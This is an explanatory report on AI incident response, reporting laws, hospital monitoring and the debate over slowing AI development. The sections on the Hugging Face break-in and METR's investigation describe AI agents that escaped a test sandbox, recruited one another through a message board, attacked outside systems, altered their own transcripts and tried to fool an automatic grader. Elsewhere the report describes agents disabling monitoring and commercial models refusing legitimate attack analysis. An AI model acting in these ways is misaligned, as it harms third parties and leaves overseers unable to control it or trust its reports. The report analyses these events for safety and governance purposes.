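The two policies lead to the same number of misses when p × m = (1 − p) × 90, where p is the share of updates that are bad and m is the number of extra misses each bad update causes. The tests in a change plan should keep p well below 11%, so for ordinary updates to a tool like this one, advance approval looks better than a full review, even with poor monitoring. The calculation changes if a bad update could kill people in a day, or if good updates bring only a tiny improvement. Under yearly checks, an update that caught one more letter every ten days would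 be worth releasing at once only if fewer than about 1.2% of updates were bad.

### Do the rules keep useful tools from patients?

No generative device has been authorised. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies build administrative software that needs no approval and wait for someone else to seek authorisation first. Covington thinks formal guidance could be several steps away, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices took years to lead to guidance.

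But the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices of other kinds, so its rules are not a general barrier to AI in medicine. Companies seem to be deterred mostly by not knowing what the agency will require. Clear requirements, even strict ones, might bring more generative tools to patients than another few years of discussion.

How much patients lose by waiting for approval depends on the tool. Delaying something like Sweden's AI-supported breast screening for years would be a loss, but it is still unclear whether the tool tested in Nairobi helps patients recover. Skipping review also has risks, as hospitals saw when Epic sold its sepsis score without FDA approval.

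ArentFox Schiff argues that rules covering a device's whole life raise barriers to entry and concentrate the market. A company with 200 customers can manage to collect 1,550 urgent letters for every update and pay hospitals to audit thousands more, but this may be impossible for a company with three customers. If regulators shared test letters and monitoring data of the kind ECRI is to collect, small companies could meet the same standard for less money. Otherwise, a hospital may have to choose its letter tool from the two or three suppliers that can afford to keep one approved.

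## What happens after a serious failure?

Suppose the letter tool does not flag a letter about a suspected cancer. A clerk skims it, and the patient waits ten weeks to see a specialist instead of two. A good response has six steps:

1. Detect the failure. The specialist notices the date on the letter and asks why the patient waited.
2. Contain it. The hospital puts clerks back on the unflagged letters that day.
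3. Report it. The hospital tells the company and, if the harm is serious, the regulator hears too.
4. Investigate it. The company finds that its software dropped the second page of the scan, which described the alarming symptom.
5. Share the lesson. Other hospitals search their unread piles for two-page scans.
6. Check the fix. The company corrects the software, and for some weeks the hospital reads a sample of two-page letters to see whether the tool now flags the urgent ones.

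The hospital can detect and contain the failure alone, but every other hospital using the tool probably has the same fault, so their patients may still be at risk.

### How aviation does it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

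In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), handles accident investigations. It decides what to investigate, can compel people to hand over evidence, and publishes its findings. The airline and the manufacturer contribute technical knowledge, but the NTSB writes the analysis. It can't fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages. Regulators and courts deal with blame separately.

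Aviation's approach would be hard to copy for AI. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, but a clerk who returns an urgent letter to the pile does not notice the mistake. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so an investigation that takes 18 months still helps the people who fly in it. A leading AI model may no longer be sold by then, although lessons about how the company tests or monitors its models would still apply. After a crash, the NTSB also takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, while most of the evidence about an AI failure stays on the company's computers.

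### Who has to report what

The main reporting laws for AI differ widely in what triggers a report.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Death or injury from a stolen model or a loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
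| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The provider | The Act's four kinds of serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Set nationally; €15 million or 3% of turnover for a provider's main duties |
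| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The provider | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| US order on automated vehicles, as amended in 2025 | Makers and operators | Crashes with the system on, or on within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for severe crashes; monthly for lesser ones involving driverless systems | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million |

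The vehicle order has by far the lowest threshold, since a driverless car that does $1,000 of damage to a parked van can trigger a report. In California, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly. Most near misses fall below California's threshold, but aviation's confidential system exists to collect them.

California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on an anonymised annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what will follow from a report. In effect, the state has combined the secrecy of a near-miss system with the high threshold of an accident investigator, but it has not created a body to investigate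 the incidents.

In Europe, a voluntary code of practice clarifies the vague reporting deadline for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

None of these rules was written with the letter tool in mind. Under US device law, the hospital would have ten working days to report a death that the tool may have contributed to, and the company would have 30 days. In Europe, most such reports would also go through device law.

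Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report later. A deadline also does not ensure that a report is complete, as California regulators discovered in 2023.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

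Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. They planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company also left it out of its first two written reports to the federal road-safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

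On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Federal and state penalties over the incomplete disclosure came to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the business by the time it stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

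Cruise dealt with the technical fault fairly easily by recalling 950 cars in November 2023 and changing how they behave after a collision. A recall could not resolve regulators' doubts about what the company had told them, and Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. Its silence about the dragging can only partly explain that outcome, because GM also cited the cost of the business and growing competition. But a human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise might well have faced a shorter suspension if it had described the dragging at once.

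### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have and relied on a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat.

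In its technical report, OpenAI lists several warnings that came before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Staff notice an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
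| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. On 5 July its engineers contained the fault they could see, but its incident response leaders did not realize that agents were communicating with one another. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the monitoring as inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test.

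Hugging Face, the victim, did better. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software using a language model picked out the attack from routine warnings. Staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to run a downloadable model on their own computers because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone planning one, and so blocked the work.

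Neither company could easily have identified the culprit alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack. Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server. After the companies shared their evidence, they identified the culprit in less than a day.

The agent behind most of the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A release gate would not have stopped it, and there was no rollout to stage or roll back. The people harmed were not customers and had not agreed to take part in a test.

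### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR, the non-profit evaluator, to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers, one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

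OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to steal, but METR concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. They feared that the grader would check how they had got each answer, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would prevent theft but do little to stop agents from trying to deceive whoever marks their work.

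This investigation had serious limits compared with one by the NTSB. OpenAI chose the dates and questions. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own response and its planned remedies, so METR could not assess why staff had let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

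The records had two problems that flight recorder data does not. Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts METR checked, though only in small ways. There was also so much material that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

METR's staff also knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to weigh that risk. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

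### What the law required, and what California did

OpenAI told the public the day after it found evidence of the connection. California normally allows 15 days for a report, but its new law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at all. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, the damage was far from catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

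SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Whether that exception applies here is debatable, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and did not ask agents to escape or falsify their records. Even if it doesn't apply, the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

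California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has this problem and that it has been open about its efforts to fix it (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

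The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting eighty incidents would bring it to $400,000, while counting a million misled users would bring it to $5 billion.

The complaint could make it harder to learn from failures. It draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents used inside the company had disabled monitoring, so other companies may decide to publish less. But the figure of 80 came out only because the state investigated. Voluntary disclosure alone would have revealed about a third of the cases. California has so far relied mainly on punishment, whereas aviation protects people who report near misses, gives accident investigators access by law, and leaves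 punishment to someone else.

It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's remedies work. The company stopped running the prototype, removed the hacking test and tightened its sandboxes. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to slow model development while it overhauled its systems. OpenAI also reports that agents are over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during the same test when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That is encouraging for customers, but OpenAI removes such protections when it measures a model's full ability.

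Removing the test prevents a repeat but provides no evidence that the new sandboxes can contain the models. Suppose one in ten large rounds of hacking tests used to end in an escape. OpenAI would need about 29 rounds without an escape to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05), and it would probably have replaced the models several times by then.

### The European inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can demand documents and get access to a model to test it, either itself or through experts it appoints. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fines in the table also apply to a company that gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information, which is roughly what Cruise did to its regulators.

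The agents' escapes are the first test of these powers. They include a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

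The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product goes on the market. Both companies were testing, so lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers the escapes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the Commission could fine a company for an unsafe chatbot but not for an unreleased model that breaks into a hospital's computers, which is very unlikely to have been the exemption's purpose.

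### Counting incidents

Since official reports are mostly secret or not required, the public depends largely on databases that volunteers and research bodies compile. The best known, the AI Incident Database, lists more than a thousand incidents and links to news reports about each. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs another, which uses software to find incidents in the news.

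These databases are good for learning what can go wrong. Before buying the letter tool, a hospital could look up failures of similar products and test the tool for each one. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. A regulator can use a group of similar cases to decide what to investigate.

They are much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

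N = u × r × c

where u is how much people use AI, r is the rate of incidents per use, and c is the share of incidents that reach the database. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. If use doubled in that year and the same share of incidents reached the news, the rate per use fell by 22% (1.56 ÷ 2 = 0.78). If use grew by only 20%, the rate rose by 30%. The count is the same in both cases.

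Some kinds of failure also get more news coverage than others. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine will probably reach the database because people film it, while an urgent letter that waits ten weeks almost certainly won't. NASA warns users of its near-miss reports about a similar problem, which arises because reporting is voluntary.

The number of incidents recorded for an AI company may depend mostly on how openly it reports them. KQED found in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. A database built from those disclosures would make these two companies look the most dangerous, even though METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

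To calculate a useful rate of misbehaviour, we would need companies to report how many agents they ran as well as how many misbehaved. METR's approximate figures for the Hugging Face attack are that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 700 attacked, so the share was at most a few per cent. We can't use this share to predict what will happen in the next test, because the agents recruited one another through a message board, and without it the number of attackers might have been close to zero.

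## Why are known safety practices adopted slowly or unevenly?

A clerk would need about three hours a day to read a random tenth of the letters that the tool does not flag. A hospital could start next week, but many would not. Researchers may never have tested whether such audits work, the hospital may not have a clerk to spare, and the law may require monitoring without specifying how to do it.

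### What researchers at the laboratories study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines how much research deals with AI in use. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team used a language model to identify 1,178 that concerned safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, such as "hospital", "finance", "hallucinations" and "persuasion".

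Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. After the team divided jointly written papers among their authors' institutions, the companies had nine papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although which models a company can release now depends partly on filters.

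The 4% is a rough measure because it depends on a chosen set of words. It includes a laboratory test on invented patients if the abstract mentions a clinician, but misses a study of a live chatbot that uses none of the words. The team also left out system cards, in which companies publish much of what they know about their models. In a more direct check, the team used two AI models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation. Only about 15% to 35% were classified as dealing substantially with systems already in use, though the models could not classify many of the papers.

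The sample also ends before OpenAI's deployment simulation and the trials in Nairobi, which show that companies publish such work at least occasionally. Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks. Academics have no product to protect, but the universities' figure is still only 6%, so another cause may be that they can rarely see how people use AI products.

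### How many hospitals and companies check their tools

The best figures on practice come from an annual American Hospital Association survey, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as a sepsis score, in their record systems. The table shows how many of those hospitals checked all or most of their models.

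| Check | All, 2023 | All, 2024 | Independent hospitals, 2024 | Hospitals in a group, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hospital's own data | 63% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Monitoring after installation | Not asked | 58% | 38% | 62% |

Including hospitals that checked only some of their models raises the 2024 figures to 82%, 74% and 79%. Other publications give similar numbers, but they are weak confirmation because they all appear to use the same annual survey. Healthcare Dive reported 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias from a study in the journal Health Affairs, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives 70.7% and 56.9% for 2024.

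Hospitals report on themselves in this survey, and only about half replied in 2024. The respondent is usually the head of information technology. At 18% of hospitals, the respondent did not know whether anyone monitored the models after installation.

Independent hospitals are the least likely to monitor their predictive AI, but they are also the least likely to use it (37%, against 86% of hospitals in a group). About 23% of all independent hospitals therefore used predictive AI without reporting that they monitored most of their models, compared with about 33% of all hospitals in a group. Since most American hospitals belong to a group, a programme that helped only the independent ones would miss most of the poorly monitored use.

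US hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 32% had it in their record systems in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Counting separate tools, the 2025 figure was 77%. The most common use is writing up notes from a recording of the consultation. Electronic records spread more slowly, even with large government subsidies. The study didn't examine what hospitals check, but Richwine and colleagues think the speed of adoption has probably made it hard to develop good governance.

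The evidence on other businesses is much weaker. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a popular claim that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small companies, monitor the AI they use. The claim comes from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, an online questionnaire of 351 people recruited mostly through newsletters, industry partners and advertising. One of the newsletters belonged to the survey's sponsor. The survey found that 48% of organisations monitored their AI, but only 30% had put generative AI into use, so some of those that did not monitor may have had nothing to monitor. For small companies, the published results give 9% in one place and 29% in another.

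About 75% of organisations said they had a policy on using AI and 54% said they had a plan for responding to incidents, but only 16% said they had tools for reporting incidents. This suggests that writing a policy is easier than putting such tools in place.

### Laws that require monitoring without a method

Europe's AI Act will require monitoring plans for high-risk systems, but TRENDS Research points out that there is no internationally agreed standard for evaluating a system in use. The international standard for managing AI requires monitoring but doesn't specify the technical methods, so it would not have helped the people at NIST's workshops who didn't know what to measure.

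Two makers of letter tools could therefore submit plans that differ greatly in how quickly they detect a problem. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, auditing a tenth of the unflagged letters would reveal the drop in about 40 days, while counting flags would take about 100. Without a standard, an inspector would have little basis for rejecting a plan that only counted flags.

The EU intends to fill this gap with harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies. The law presumes that a company following them complies with the requirements they cover. The standards are late, which is partly why the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties have not changed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028, seven years after the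 Commission proposed it.

The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to develop the methods. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo also thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so even a good standard would only partly address the objection.

How the standards bodies work is also in dispute. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards can settle details that lawmakers left open, such as how many letters to sample, so outsiders have good reason to ask who argued for what.

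### Who pays and who benefits

The hospital pays for an audit, but most of the benefit goes to patients and to other hospitals with the same tool. Suppose ten similar hospitals use the tool and a fault affects them all at once. If they pool their results, each needs to read only 1% of its unflagged letters to find the fault as quickly as one hospital reading 93 a day alone. That 1% is about nine letters a day, which is about 20 minutes' work.

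If one of the ten hospitals stops reading letters, the other nine will find the fault in about 44 days instead of 40. Its manager saves time and loses very little. But if all ten managers reason this way, nobody reads any letters. A contract that requires every hospital using the tool to take part would solve the problem, but general advice to audit probably would not.

AI companies have the same problem with far more money at stake. A company that delays a model loses sales, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Ordinary businesses report similar pressure. In Gradient Flow's survey, the most common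 obstacle to better governance was the rush to get products to market, named by 45% of respondents and 56% of technical leaders, who have to deliver the products.

Competition can also spread good practice. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI made agreements with embedded assessors a few weeks after Anthropic did, which would fit this account. However, a White House accord had already recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so rivalry may not have been the reason. Competition also spreads only practices that recruits and customers can see, and few people will choose an employer for how well it audits its logs.

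### Private data and scarce expertise

The companies that know most about how people use AI have little reason to publish what they know, because their logs might reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation, which could lead to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access. Companies would supply privacy-protected records of what their systems did and details of each version. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more in confidence, and regulators could demand the rest.

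In return, companies would get some protection from liability. American law already has such an arrangement for banks, which must report suspicious transactions. It shields them from civil claims over reports made in good faith and keeps the reports secret. But people harmed by an AI system might find it harder to sue if companies had similar protection. Privacy would also be hard to guarantee, since researchers have challenged the privacy protection in Anthropic's Clio.

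Checking a tool takes skilled staff and money as well as data. In the hospital survey, 65% of large hospitals monitored most of their models, compared with 53% of small ones. The gap between hospitals in a group and independent ones was twice as wide. One likely reason is that a group can employ a single team to test a tool for all its hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test models on their own data.

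Regulators have to spread their expertise thinly. Conteh and colleagues describe how the United States divides the work. The FDA reviews medical devices, one health agency certifies record software, another influences hospitals through payment rules, and the Federal Trade Commission deals with false claims about products. No single body is responsible for a tool from development to retirement, and each must compete with technology companies to hire people who understand AI.

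### Acting before the evidence is in

Even regulators who have the staff must decide when to act, a difficulty that the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on weak evidence, they may impose a measure that turns out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, people remain unprotected from the risk in the meantime.

How bad it is to wait for evidence depends on the kind of harm. A hospital can run a tool in shadow mode for a month, without using its output in care, and no patient suffers. But a regulator learns very little about rare catastrophes by waiting. Three years without one rules out only rates above about one a year, by the statistical rule of three. Ruling out rates above one a decade would take about 30 years without a catastrophe, and today's models will be out of use long before then.

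Random audits, incident reports and time-limited approvals ease the dilemma because they produce evidence and are easy to reverse. A ban, by contrast, produces no evidence about how the tool would have performed. But even a reporting rule can come too early if lawmakers don't yet know what to ask for. California's rule, for example, apparently did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The dispute over pace

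People who agree that safeguards lag behind capability disagree about which of the two to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the effects. They want to reform institutions, not just preserve them. For example, if AI speeds up drug design, clinical trials become the bottleneck, so they would ask whether computer simulation could make testing quicker. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a society that can withstand failures and misuse, with alignment as only one of several defences.

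Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under its control. Evidence from hospitals gives this view mixed support. Hospitals adopted note-writing software quickly, within a year or two. But the FDA has still not authorised a generative AI device, so institutions have held back at least some of the riskier uses.

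An AI laboratory faces far fewer obstacles when it uses its own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safeguards can catch up. His two reasons were AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

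Amodei's argument for a slowdown depends on developers using the extra time well. He concedes that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers need to study. Today's models do show it, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. A slowdown that bound every company would also protect Anthropic's position, which the essay presents as a benefit because developers could do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

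Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Under its plan, if China refused, research would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, but estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

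They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align very capable models. If a year or two is enough, the United States could perhaps take that time on its own, since Amodei estimates that it leads China by up to a year. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, no American lead is long enough and an agreement with China becomes essential. Nobody has a good way to measure how long the work will take, so both sides rely heavily on judgement.

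Delaying deployment also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Kapoor and colleagues complain about resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, and about bans on legal advice from AI. Human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars, according to the company's own comparison. That is a strong reason to let Waymo expand, at least on city streets.

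The same argument is weaker for a model that nobody has trained yet, because the model's benefits are still a forecast. Hospitals can also adopt existing tools faster while the development of new models slows. A pause in training would not lead any hospital to read its unflagged letters.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reform institutions, which set the pace | Agents keep failing at open-ended research, and results from the same tool depend mostly on how an organisation uses it | A serious harm that spreads within days, before any institution can respond |
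| Slow down so that safeguards catch up | Outside evaluators find that delays made models measurably safer, and rivals adopt them too | Delays bring no measurable gain, or careless rivals use them to take the lead |
| Pause now and seek an agreement with China | Fixes that work on one generation of models fail on the next, and AI speeds up AI research as forecast | Alignment methods keep working as models improve, or China would clearly use a pause to overtake |
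| Stop withholding useful tools | Large trials find fewer deaths or injuries where people use the tools | Large trials find no benefit, or serious harms appear that earlier trials missed |

There is some early evidence on the first row. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That fits Epoch's finding that models struggle with research tasks, but both results could soon be out of date.

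Evidence on Amodei's view may come early in 2027, when Anthropic is due to start training its next model if it is satisfied with its progress. The evaluators inside the company could report what had improved during the six weeks, but they would find it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the delay and how much from the engineers Anthropic had already moved to security work.
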